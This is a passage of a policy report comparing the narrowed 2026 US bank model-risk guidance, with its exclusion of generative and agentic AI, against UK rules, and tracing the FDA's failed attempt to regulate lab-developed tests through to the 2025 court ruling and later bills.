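The agencies expected much less of a bank with a few moderately complex models than of one that used models extensively, according to a copy of the guidance on the FDIC's website. Some firms that the agencies did not supervise followed the guidance anyway. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, says that financial technology companies, insurers and asset managers based their own frameworks on it because nobody had published anything more concrete.

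### Tools that did not count as models

A bank could avoid all this work by deciding that a tool was not a model. Software that sorts customers' complaints by topic produces a label, and a chatbot produces sentences. A bank could reasonably argue that neither output is a quantitative estimate, even though both programs run on statistics, and leave the programs off its inventory.

The OCC told examiners in its handbook, as quoted in RiskTemplate's *AI Model Risk Management Checklist* (2026), that controls should match the risk of the function the AI supports, whether or not the bank classed the AI as a model. In a 2021 joint statement on software that looks for money laundering, regulators let each bank decide whether such a system was a model, but said that it needed sound risk management either way.

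That answer made the label less important but did not specify which checks a bank should run. RiskTemplate (2026) reports that banks could not get a clear answer on whether a tool built on a large language model fell under the guidance, and that validation teams were applying fixed annual reviews to models that changed continuously. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, said the old guidance had "created a great deal of regulatory uncertainty".

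### The replacement of April 2026

The three agencies issued the new guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve numbered it SR 26-2, and the OCC numbered it Bulletin 2026-13. The table compares it with the 2011 version, using the text of the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

| Point | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | A "complex" method of this kind, excluding simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
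| Model risk | Adverse consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused models | Adverse financial consequences associated with models |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in building or using the model | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| How often | Review at least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Staff overrides | Track and analyse them | Not mentioned |
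| Which banks | All, in proportion to their use of models, though the FDIC generally left out banks under $1 billion | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Outside the scope |

Much of the old framework remains. The agencies still discuss effective challenge and describe validation in terms of sound design, monitoring and comparison with outcomes. They still expect banks, in most cases, to validate a model before first using it. When urgent business needs lead a bank to use a model before validating it, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until it is validated. They now describe a model inventory as common industry practice rather than something each bank should have.

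The new wording on model risk matters more for borrowers than the narrower definition does. The agencies' 2011 wording covered adverse consequences in general and gave financial loss as one example. Validators already had little reason to look for good applicants whom a model wrongly rejected, and those who follow the new wording have even less.

The $30 billion threshold leaves out the great majority of US banks, although those banks hold a much smaller share of the industry's assets. A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it relies heavily on complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking. The OCC tells community banks that the guidance applies to all of them "subject to the limitations discussed", but those limitations exclude most of them. In 2025, it had already told them that they did not have to validate their models every year.

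The agencies also withdrew several older documents:

- the 2011 guidance itself
- the 2021 statement on models used against money laundering
- the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk, which told examiners to match controls to the function
- a 1997 OCC bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models, with an appendix on compliance issues

The loss of the handbook booklet is the most relevant to new kinds of AI, because the booklet contained the answer to banks that said a tool was not a model.

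### How much a bank may ignore

The agencies promise not to criticise banks that depart from the new guidance, but they say in a footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated its mortgage model would therefore have to show that the omission was unsafe or illegal, not just that the guidance recommends validation. This is much easier to show after the model has caused losses.

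The 2011 guidance was not a regulation either, but banks often treated it as one. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that the guidance led banks to spend heavily on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures, and that examiners and banks were applying it more prescriptively than the agencies had meant, especially at community banks. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* adds that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule. That finding supports the complaint that the regulators had imposed binding duties without the usual procedure.

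Other changes in supervision make the promise more significant. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. The senator feared the policies would obstruct oversight of AI risks. If examiners need stronger grounds for any criticism, they are even less likely to object to a missing validation report.

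### The exclusion and what has followed it

The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI in a footnote to the definition of a model. The one reason they give is that these tools are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The guidance still covers other AI, such as a machine-learning model that predicts default.

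The OCC's old handbook told examiners to look at a tool's function, so a tool that influenced loan decisions needed strong controls whatever it was made of, whereas the 2026 exclusion depends on the technology. If a bank replaced its credit score with a language model that estimated each applicant's chance of default, the new tool would do the same job, probably less transparently, and would fall outside the guidance.

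The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They had apparently not published it by late November. A request for information only gathers comments, so any guidance based on it would take longer still. RegReport's *Agencies' RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021) describes an earlier request, from March 2021, in which five agencies, including the consumer finance and credit union regulators, sought comments on how financial institutions use and govern AI.

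Supervisors kept asking banks about these tools. In June, *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (The Financial Express, 2026) reported that regulators were questioning banks in writing and in conversation to understand how they used AI, but were not yet prescribing anything. By October, six people familiar with the matter had said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

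On 4 November the OCC went further on its own, issuing a framework for its examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the agency's new term for what it used to call AI, adopted following an executive order that autumn. The framework covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. The OCC says the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic tools, since the April guidance already deals with the rest.

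The framework returns to the idea behind the old handbook. Examiners may give more weight to what would happen if a tool failed, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people watch it than to how technically sophisticated it is. The OCC's example is a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

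But the framework imposes no duties on banks. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that it sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, although it shows banks what examiners may ask about. The OCC uses "may" and "could" almost throughout. It also supervises only national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks.

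State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has issued questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State-chartered banks also have a federal supervisor, so a bank could now face detailed questions about its chatbot from its state regulator and none from its federal one.

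### Three credit tools at one bank

Consider a national bank with $80 billion in assets that uses three tools to decide on personal loans. The figures here are invented.

The first tool is a logistic scorecard, a standard statistical formula. It gives each applicant a total z and converts it into a probability of default, p:

z = −3 + 0.8 × (1 if the applicant missed a payment last year, otherwise 0) + 1.2 × (share of available credit in use)

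p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An applicant who missed a payment and uses half of the available credit has a z of −1.6 and a 17% probability of default. Without the missed payment, z would be −2.4 and the probability 8%. If the bank rejects everyone above 10%, the missed payment causes the rejection.

The guidance covers this scorecard. Calculating a score takes only simple arithmetic, but the weights are based on statistical theory, so the exclusion for simple arithmetic should not apply. The bank can also test the scorecard easily. If 1,000 borrowers are each given an 8% risk, about 80 should default, and if 120 do, the weights are wrong. The test includes only approved borrowers, because the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

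The second tool is a machine-learning model that combines hundreds of decision trees and uses far more data than the first. The guidance covers it too, as AI that is neither generative nor agentic. No short formula explains the model's decisions, so the agencies suggest that validators may find it more practical to use interpretability measures or compare it with other models than to evaluate its theory.

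The third tool is an agent built on a language model. It collects an applicant's payslips, bank statements and letters, and writes a half-page summary for the underwriter, the employee who decides on the loan. If an applicant's letter explains that a missed payment was the previous lender's mistake and the agent leaves this out, an underwriter who reads only the summary will probably reject the application. The guidance does not apply to the agent, although the agent may affect the outcome as much as the score does.

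| Tool | Under the 2011 guidance | Under the 2026 guidance | What else applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic scorecard | Covered | Covered | Safety-and-soundness rules and fair-lending law |
| Machine-learning model | Covered | Covered | The same |
| Language-model agent | Doubtful, because a summary is not a number | Not covered | The same, plus the bank's own policies, the OCC's November framework and guidance on vendors |

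The old guidance did not clearly cover the agent, so the loss was the handbook's instruction to match controls to the function. The OCC's framework has partly replaced that instruction since November. Under the framework, the bank may write down what the agent is for and which data it may see, assess how serious and how reversible its errors would be, and decide when a person must step in. The OCC distinguishes a person who approves each output before the bank uses it from one who monitors the system and can intervene. The underwriter is the first kind, but only if he or she has time to open the original documents. The experiments on human review give little reason to rely on reviewers who see only what the software shows them.

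Small changes to the design could bring part of the agent's work back under the guidance. If the agent also read each applicant's income from the payslips and passed it to the scorecard, the bank would have to consider those figures when it assessed the quality of the scorecard's inputs. Validators might then test how often the agent misreads a payslip, but still not how often its summaries leave out something important.

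The bank would probably rent the language model from a technology company. Tyche Consulting notes that 2023 interagency guidance on third-party risk still governs models that banks get from vendors. The guidance helps a bank choose and monitor its suppliers, but it does not specifically address testing a summary for omissions. The agencies have proposed a replacement and extended its comment period in November.

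### Lenders that bank supervisors do not examine

Many Americans borrow from mortgage companies, online lenders and other firms that take no deposits. These firms have no federal supervisor responsible for their soundness, so neither version of the model guidance was addressed to them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can examine some of them, including mortgage and payday lenders, and states license many, but both mainly check whether lenders treat customers lawfully.

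The guidance can still reach such a firm through a partner bank. If an online company finds and scores the customers while the bank makes the loans, the bank is responsible for validating the company's model as a vendor's product, possibly without seeing the code, which the company can keep secret. If the same company lends under its own state licence, no bank is involved and nobody expects a validation. Many of these firms had voluntarily copied SR 11-7, so the change in April may lead them to relax or rewrite their policies even though it never applied to them.

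The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) is the federal regulator of credit unions, which are cooperatives owned by their members. It offers less guidance on models than banking regulators do. The GAO's May 2025 report *Artificial Intelligence: Use and Oversight in Financial Services* found that most financial regulators were overseeing AI through existing laws, guidance and examinations, but it found two gaps at the NCUA.

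The NCUA's guidance on model risk was too limited in scope and detail to show credit unions or the agency's own staff how to manage AI models. The GAO recommended that the NCUA extend it to more kinds of model, and the NCUA generally agreed. Bank regulators can examine the technology companies that supply banks, but the NCUA had no such power over companies that supply credit unions. Only Congress can grant that power, and the GAO had been asking it to do so since 2015.

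The second gap probably matters more in practice. A small credit union is unlikely to build its own language model or credit model, and it has few staff who could question a vendor's claims about one. The NCUA and the three bank agencies have proposed guidance on managing third-party risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). If they adopt it, credit unions should have better advice on vetting vendors, but the NCUA still could not inspect a vendor.

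The GAO advised the NCUA to make its guidance more detailed and cover more models, but 11 months later the bank agencies made their own guidance shorter and narrower. Both could be right, since the bank agencies thought examiners had applied their earlier guidance too strictly, while the NCUA had hardly any guidance. But a credit union regulator that now uses the bank agencies' guidance as a template will find nothing in it on generative AI.

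### The British definition

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, took a different approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23, published in May 2023 and effective a year later. The statement sets out five principles, which cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the risk when a model performs badly.

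The British definition of a model begins almost word for word like the 2011 American one, but it allows the output to be qualitative as well as quantitative. This removes the argument that a tool is not a model because it produces words. The agent that summarises loan applications would probably count as a model. The British authority also asks banks to consider applying parts of the framework to complex rule-based tools that materially affect decisions. The US agencies now exclude such tools.

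SS1/23 has no exemption for generative AI. When banks judge how complex a new kind of model is, the authority suggests that they consider whether it uses unstructured data, how well people can explain its results, and whether bias could have entered through the data or the designers. Banks then apply stricter controls to the models that matter most. The authority also expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole framework, who then has to answer for any tool left off the list.

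The statement is narrower in one respect, because it applies only to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their regulatory capital. This excludes smaller lenders without that permission, much as the American guidance mostly excludes banks under $30 billion. The statement sets expectations, not rules, but unlike American regulators, the authority has not promised to refrain from criticizing banks that depart from its guidance.

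### Whether the newest tools needed guidance most

The agencies had good reasons to revise the 2011 text. They cite 15 years of supervisory experience, comments from the industry and advances in modelling. A yearly review makes little sense for a model that a supplier may change every few weeks, and tests designed for numerical forecasts don't transfer easily to free text. A validator can check credit scores by counting defaults, but someone must decide what a good summary contains before a validator can check one. If the agencies had written detailed tests for language models in April, some would probably have been out of date by the autumn, and banks might have kept running them to satisfy examiners.

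Critics reply that the agencies gave the least guidance on the newest and least understood tools. The opinion piece on unanswered questions makes this point about agentic AI, which bankers now have to work out for themselves. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federal agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and that state attorneys general have asked Congress to do the opposite.

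Others, including Harker (2026) in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, think examiners can manage without new rules because they already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* stresses that banks must still manage the risks even where the agencies give no guidance. This is true in law, and a large bank with an experienced validation team will probably extend its old methods to new tools. The obligation is less reassuring at a bank that wants to cut costs, because its examiner can no longer cite a passage describing good practice.

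The timing weakens the agencies' case, because the OCC expected generative and agentic AI to move into important decisions while it had no specific guidance on validating these tools. In a report published that spring, it said banks might consider using them more widely for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The report also listed difficulties, including poor explainability, poisoned data and validation methods that are still developing.

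The novelty of generative AI is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but it does not explain why the agencies withheld their general principles. Under those principles, banks should state a model's purpose, test it before use, have independent people question it and monitor its performance, all with wide discretion. The OCC accepted in November that some of these principles may be instructive for generative AI, and the British authority had applied a similar set without an exemption since 2024. The agencies could have kept the handbook's function-based approach while they gathered comments. The November framework largely restores that approach for national banks, though only as something examiners may consider. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC could adopt the same framework for the banks they supervise without waiting for the request for information.

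## Lab-developed tests: how the exemption arose, was challenged and survived

In March 2025 a federal judge ruled that the FDA had no power to regulate lab-developed tests (LDTs). The agency had left them mostly unregulated since 1976 and had spent nearly 15 years trying to change that. It had thought it could regulate LDTs whenever it chose, just as bank regulators can extend their guidance to generative AI.

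### One test, two laws

Lab-developed tests (LDTs) are used only in the laboratory that designs them, unlike test kits, which a manufacturer packages and sells to many laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service, LDTs include genomic tests for cancer, some COVID-19 tests and most newborn screening tests.

Congress created the modern system of device regulation in 1976. The FDA enforced it for test kits but generally not for tests that laboratories made for their own use. The FDA says in the preamble to *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) that this enforcement discretion developed as a matter of practice. In 1976 laboratories mostly made such tests in small numbers for local patients, often to diagnose rare diseases. Specialists ran them by hand, and the doctors who used the results worked in the institution responsible for the patient, so many of the people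 who could notice a mistake were nearby.

The other law is the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which strengthened a 1967 act. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, administers it. Every laboratory that tests human samples for patient care needs a certificate. A laboratory that develops its own tests must meet the requirements for high-complexity testing, and its director must be a doctor or hold a doctorate in a relevant science. In proficiency testing, which takes place several times a year, staff analyse samples from an outside organisation that already knows the right answers. Inspectors also visit regularly.

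CLIA regulates how well a laboratory works. The laboratory has to establish a new test's analytical validity, meaning that the test measures what it is supposed to measure, but no outsider has to see the data before the laboratory starts reporting results. CLIA does not address clinical validity, which Papagiannopoulos defines in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* as how accurately a test identifies or predicts a clinical condition.

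Laboratories could correctly identify a variant of a gene called KIF6, and doctors used the result to predict which patients would benefit most from statins. Larger studies then found that the variant did not predict this. Because the test read the gene correctly, a CLIA inspector had no reason to object to it, even though it was clinically useless. The FDA refused to approve a kit version in 2011, but a laboratory could still offer the test as its own.

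The table compares the federal rules for a moderate-risk test sold as a kit with those for the same test offered as an LDT.

| | Kit | LDT |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review before use | FDA, usually through a 510(k) | None |
| Evidence that the result is clinically meaningful | FDA examines it | No general requirement |
| Public list of tests | The maker lists the kit with the FDA | None |
| Faults that harm patients | The maker reports them to the FDA | The laboratory investigates complaints itself |
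| Focus of inspections | Design and manufacture | Running of the laboratory |

### From local tests to national ones

The FDA's definition of an LDT requires the test to stay in one laboratory but does not limit where the samples come from. As transport improved and demand for genetic testing grew, a company could build one large laboratory and have doctors across the country send it samples. Myriad Genetics, for example, used its laboratory in Utah to test patients throughout the United States for inherited BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutations, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

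By 2024 the FDA thought most of the original reasons for leniency no longer applied. Many LDTs relied on complex instruments and software instead of manual techniques. Laboratories ran them in large volumes for patients they had no connection with, and used them to screen for common diseases or guide cancer treatment. The agency estimated that 1,181 laboratories offered about 79,000 tests. It also suspected that some companies were offering tests as LDTs that did not meet the definition because more than one organisation had designed or made them.

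The practice also affected competition, because if two companies offered tests for the same mutation, only the one selling a kit had to show the FDA its evidence. Many commenters on the FDA's proposal wanted a "level playing field" and argued that ending the exemption would encourage kit makers to innovate. Laboratories, though, saw the exemption as good for patients, because it let labs respond quickly to new research and offer tests for diseases too rare to interest a kit maker.

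### Which parts of Theranos relied on the exemption

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. From 2013 it sold tests to the public through Walgreens pharmacies, mostly in Arizona. Theranos is the best-known company to use the LDT exemption, but only some of its activities depended on the exemption.

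| Activity | Did it rely on the LDT exemption? |
|---|---|
| About a dozen types of test on the Edison, the company's own machine | Yes, because Theranos designed and built the tests and ran them in its own laboratory |
| Diluted finger-prick samples on modified commercial analysers | Yes, because the changes turned other companies' tests into its own |
| Ordinary blood samples on unmodified commercial analysers | No, because these were standard tests that the FDA had already authorised |
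| A herpes test | Not after July 2015, when the FDA cleared it |
| The "nanotainer", a tiny tube for collecting blood | No. Theranos treated it as a low-risk device that needed no review, but FDA inspectors decided in 2015 that it was an uncleared Class II device |
| Statements to investors | No, because securities and fraud law applied |

Without the exemption, Theranos would have had to give the FDA accuracy data for its Edison tests before selling them. The company deceived its investors and might also have submitted false data to the FDA, but it would have had to answer a reviewer's questions.

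CMS uncovered the problems through a CLIA inspection of Theranos's California laboratory in late 2015, after a complaint from a former employee. It concluded that some of the laboratory's practices put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos voided two years of Edison results, and in July 2016 CMS announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but not patients.

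Regulators shut the laboratory down under CLIA without relying on the device law, but only after patients had been receiving unreliable results for about two years and an insider had alerted the agency.

### Attempts to end the exemption, 1992 to 2022

The FDA first suggested in 1992 that it might regulate these tests, then called "home brew". Laboratories objected, and the agency assured them that it did not intend to use its authority routinely. It claimed the authority again in 1996 and 1997, in rules about test ingredients, but still did not regulate the tests themselves.

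In June 2010 the FDA announced that it was reconsidering the exemption. Its 2014 draft guidance would have phased in device requirements over nine years. In 2016 the House Appropriations Committee told the agency to stop work on the guidance and let Congress write a law instead. In January 2017 the FDA published a discussion paper and said it would not finalise the draft.

The pandemic shifted the debate over LDTs against the FDA. The agency's leniency had never covered tests for declared public health emergencies, so in early 2020 laboratories needed its authorisation to use coronavirus tests they had developed themselves. Many blamed this requirement for delaying testing. In August 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, announced that the FDA would not require premarket review of LDTs unless it first went through formal rulemaking. The department's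 general counsel had also written a memo questioning the FDA's authority over LDTs, on the ground that they were services and not goods. HHS withdrew the policy in November 2021, under the next administration.

Congress came closest to settling the matter in 2022 with the VALID Act. The bill would have created a new legal category, the in vitro clinical test, for kits and LDTs alike, and given the FDA authority over both. According to the College of American Pathologists' *Senate HELP Committee Advances VALID Act to Senate Floor*, the bill would have exempted every LDT already in use. The Senate health committee added it to must-pass legislation renewing the fees companies pay for FDA reviews. The House had approved its own version of that legislation, without the VALID Act, by 392 votes to 28, and the final law left the act out. Sponsors reintroduced the bill in 2023, but it did not pass.

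### The 2024 rule

The FDA proposed its own rule in October 2023, received more than 6,500 comments, and published the final version on 6 May 2024. The agency added ten words to the regulation's description of test products as devices: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The rest was in an accompanying policy that would have ended the general leniency in five stages.

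| Stage | Start | What the FDA would have begun to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2025 | Reports of harm, malfunctions and corrections, and files of complaints |
| 2 | May 2026 | Registration, listing, labelling and rules for clinical studies |
| 3 | May 2027 | Most remaining quality requirements, including controls on test design |
| 4 | November 2027 | Premarket review of high-risk tests |
| 5 | May 2028 | Premarket review of moderate-risk tests, and of the low-risk tests that need it |

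The FDA would have required reporting first and review last, so it would have learned which tests existed and which ones caused harm before it had to review any.

The agency also kept several exemptions within the policy. It did not intend to require premarket review, or compliance with most quality requirements, for tests already on the market unless laboratories changed them significantly. It planned to treat some tests that a health system makes for its own patients the same way, when nothing else meets their needs. Tests that New York State had approved would not need FDA review, and the agency would not enforce its requirements for most tests made by military and veterans' hospitals. It worried that patients would otherwise lose tests they relied on. The policy would mainly have affected the roughly 10,000 new tests the agency expected each year, so a poor test already on sale before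 the rule came out could have avoided review.

The FDA estimated that the rule would cost $1.29 billion a year over 20 years and bring benefits of $3.51 billion a year, using a 7% discount rate. Most of the benefits came from avoiding harm to patients whom faulty tests would have misdiagnosed. The estimates ranged from $0.57 billion to $3.56 billion for costs and from $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion for benefits. With the lowest benefit estimate and the central cost estimate, the rule would have cost more than it was worth.

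The estimate of benefits was the weaker of the two. It depended on how often faulty LDTs cause misdiagnosis, but the FDA said there was no reliable inventory of the tests on the market or their errors. The exemption had kept the agency from collecting this evidence, which it needed to justify ending the exemption.

### The ruling of 31 March 2025

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, whose members include the testing companies Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued three weeks after the rule came out. The Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society, filed its own suit that August, and the two cases ended up before Judge Sean Jordan in the Eastern District of Texas. Papagiannopoulos explains the judge's reasoning in detail.

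The main question was whether an LDT is a device. The legal definition lists instruments, machines, implants, laboratory reagents and similar articles, and Judge Jordan observed that every term refers to a physical object. In the judge's view, an LDT is a service that trained professionals perform at a doctor's request, and using devices to perform it does not make the service a device. Similarly, the FDA regulates X-ray machines but not a radiologist's reading of the X-ray.

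The FDA had argued that the chemicals, instruments and other parts of a test work together as a "test system", a physical thing no matter who assembles it. Judge Jordan replied that the agency had invented this term and that it confused a package of articles that a company sells, such as a COVID-19 test kit, with a collection of tools that laboratory staff temporarily bring together to provide a service.

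The judge then considered CLIA. Congress had legislated on devices in 1938 and 1976 and on laboratories in 1967 and 1988, and had never indicated that the two sets of laws overlapped. A House report on the 1988 bill described the existing federal regulation of laboratories without mentioning device law, and called for a "unified regulatory mechanism". The judge reasoned that if the FDA had held authority over laboratory tests since 1976, the 1988 law would have been largely pointless.

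The FDA's history also weakened its case. The agency told the court it had claimed authority over laboratory-made tests since 1977, but the judge found no such claim before 1992. Violating device law can be a crime, so the FDA's reading implied that tens of thousands of laboratory professionals had been breaking the law for decades. The judge found it implausible that they had avoided prosecution only because the agency chose not to enforce the law.

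Under the Chevron doctrine, courts used to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in June 2024, less than two months after the FDA published its rule, and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judge Jordan did so and found the statute's text clear. Papagiannopoulos thinks the FDA might have won under the old doctrine.

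The plaintiffs had also argued, under the major questions doctrine, that a decision of such economic and political importance needed clear authorisation from Congress. The judge did not need to decide that point, or whether the FDA had weighed the evidence reasonably, because the statute settled the case. The ruling therefore does not show that the FDA was wrong about the quality of LDTs.

The argument from CLIA is less convincing than the argument from the definition. CLIA covers every clinical laboratory, including the many that run only FDA-authorised kits, so it would still have served a purpose if the FDA had also regulated LDTs. The FDA plausibly argued that CLIA deals with how well a laboratory performs a test, while device law deals with whether the test is well designed. CMS itself had agreed that CLIA was no substitute for FDA oversight.

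The comparison with surgeons works best for the kind of laboratory that existed in 1976. A national laboratory is much closer to a manufacturer, because it runs the same fixed procedure on thousands of samples from people its staff never meet, while a surgeon adapts each operation to the patient. Still, the judge had to interpret the words Congress wrote, which describe objects. The judge also defined the service as one that professionals perform within a single laboratory, but did not explain what would happen if several organisations had developed the test together.

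### No appeal, and a stronger exemption

Judge Jordan set the rule aside nationwide, five weeks before its first stage was due to begin. The government had argued for relief limited to the plaintiffs and their members, but the judge considered this impractical because so many laboratories belonged to the two associations. Sending the rule back to the FDA for a better explanation would also have been pointless, because the agency had no power to issue the rule.

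The FDA did not appeal. Papagiannopoulos connects this with the new administration's general preference for less regulation. An appeal was also legally risky, because a loss would have bound every federal trial judge in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A single trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, so a later administration could in theory defend the same reading of the statute elsewhere, though it would have to start again with an opinion against it and without the deference courts used to give agencies.

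On 19 September 2025 the FDA deleted the ten words. Its *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) revises the cost and benefit estimates, in 2024 dollars. By the central estimates, losing the rule would save $1.44 billion a year and forgo $3.72 billion a year in benefits, a net loss to the public of about $2.3 billion a year. The FDA noted that the cost and benefit ranges overlap, so the rule's costs might have exceeded its benefits, and that the estimates leave out any effect on innovation.

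The FDA's attempt to end the exemption made it stronger. Before 2024, the exemption rested on enforcement discretion, which the FDA believed it could withdraw, and that uncertainty gave laboratories a reason to be careful with their riskiest tests. The exemption now rests on a judge's reading of the statute, so changing it would probably take an act of Congress. The FDA still regulates the kits and components that laboratories buy, and Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026) predicts that the agency will concentrate on those and on serious risks to public health. There is a separate dispute over whether the judge's reasoning also protects software.

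### What the evidence shows about quality

In November 2015 the FDA published 20 case studies of LDTs that it said had harmed patients or could have. They included the KIF6 test and OvaSure, a blood test for ovarian cancer whose false alarms could have led women to have healthy ovaries removed. Labcorp, which sold OvaSure, withdrew it in 2008 after a warning from the FDA, which said the test was not an LDT because researchers at Yale had designed it.

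The FDA's 20 cases show that bad tests reached patients, and that some of them failed on clinical validity, which CLIA does not cover. They do not show how common the problem is, because the FDA chose them from many thousands of tests. Some were poor examples of what premarket review would have prevented. One involved Duke University tests meant to match cancer patients with chemotherapy drugs. Doctors used them only in clinical trials, and the underlying problem was unreliable research data.

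The best direct comparisons involve cancer tests, and their results conflict. In its 2024 rule, the FDA relied on a study in which 19 laboratories used their own tests on the same samples. Only seven reported every genetic variant correctly, and the laboratories' tests were less accurate overall than the parallel test the FDA had authorised. Critics who reanalysed the data put the number of fully correct laboratories at eight. Counting only perfect scores may make the laboratories look worse than they are, because missing one variant counts the same as missing ten. But the result is a reason for concern, because a missed variant can keep a patient from getting the right drug.

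Laboratories prefer to cite the results of proficiency testing. In its comments to CMS, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues that compared laboratory-developed and FDA-approved tests for mutations in three cancer genes. Across nearly 6,900 results, both kinds were more than 97% accurate. The researchers also found that more than 60% of the laboratories using approved kits had modified them, which made those tests laboratory-developed too. The legal distinction between the two groups is therefore much less clear in practice.

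Both studies can be right. Proficiency samples mostly test for well-known mutations, and staff know they are being assessed, so a laboratory can do well on these samples and still miss a less common variant. Both studies measured only whether laboratories found what was in the sample, so neither examined clinical validity.

New York State gives the closest indication of what premarket review would find, because it reviews many LDTs before laboratories can use them on New Yorkers' samples. It told the FDA that more than half of laboratories' original applications could not be approved as submitted. The problems included faulty designs, inadequate validation data and "process problems that call into question the reliability of the ...". This evidence carries more weight than the FDA's own case studies because the state's reviewers are not defending FDA jurisdiction. But like the FDA's record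 of holds on radiology software, it does not show how many applicants fixed a faulty test and how many only sent more data.

The FDA saw similar defects in LDTs that laboratories submitted voluntarily. It judged that many of these tests could have led to missed diagnoses or wrong treatment if laboratories had used them as first submitted. But the submissions were not a random sample, so they can't show how LDTs compare with kits in general.

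Some faults are hard for any single laboratory to find. The FDA learned from several manufacturers' reports that high doses of biotin, a common vitamin supplement, were distorting the results of certain blood tests. It used its device list to find the affected kits, and their makers redesigned them. It could not do the same for LDTs, because laboratories do not list them or report faults to the agency. Some laboratories may still be using tests with the same flaw. This is a strong argument for requiring laboratories to list their tests and report faults, which would have cost them far less than premarket review.

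### Bills since the ruling

Representative Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the Enhancing CLIA Act on 19 May 2026. It is the only bill introduced since the ruling that would change the law on LDTs. According to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026), it would write the court's result into law by stating that LDTs are not devices, and would give CMS more power over them.

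Laboratories would need a "reasonable assurance of analytical and clinical validity" for every LDT they use on patients. This would be the first general federal standard of clinical validity for these tests. No one would check compliance in advance, and Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog, calls the standard "self-determined". CMS could investigate and order a laboratory to stop offering a test if it received credible and verifiable information that the test did not meet the standard.

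Laboratories would also have to submit details of their tests to a central database and report errors that caused serious harm, within five days if someone died. These duties would fix the problem the biotin case exposed. The database would contain less information about evidence, because only new tests without an outside endorsement would need a summary of their clinical validity.

A laboratory could seek that endorsement, called a supplemental affirmation, from the FDA or another certified reviewer. Approval by New York or coverage under MolDx, a programme that assesses molecular tests for Medicare, would count automatically. Once a test was endorsed, CMS could not challenge its validity for the endorsed uses, and it could serve as the official companion diagnostic for a new drug. These benefits would give laboratories a commercial reason to submit important tests for review, though those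 with weak tests would have the least reason to do so.

The bill would also broaden the definition of an LDT to let laboratories under common ownership share a test, so a company could develop it at one site and run it at others. The FDA had complained that companies were already stretching the single-laboratory rule, and the bill would make part of that practice lawful. A company that sold its procedure to unrelated laboratories would still be selling a device.

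The House referred the bill to two committees (U.S. Congress, *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026*, 2026). It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, and because Dunn is retiring, someone else would have to reintroduce it. CMS can update its CLIA rules without waiting for Congress, and over the summer it asked the public how it should do so. In its September reply, the Association for Molecular Pathology wrote that laboratories should use only clinically and analytically valid tests, and credited the existing system of certification and accreditation with producing safe, high-quality testing.

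## Hospital-built AI, and how the AI exemptions compare with lab-developed tests

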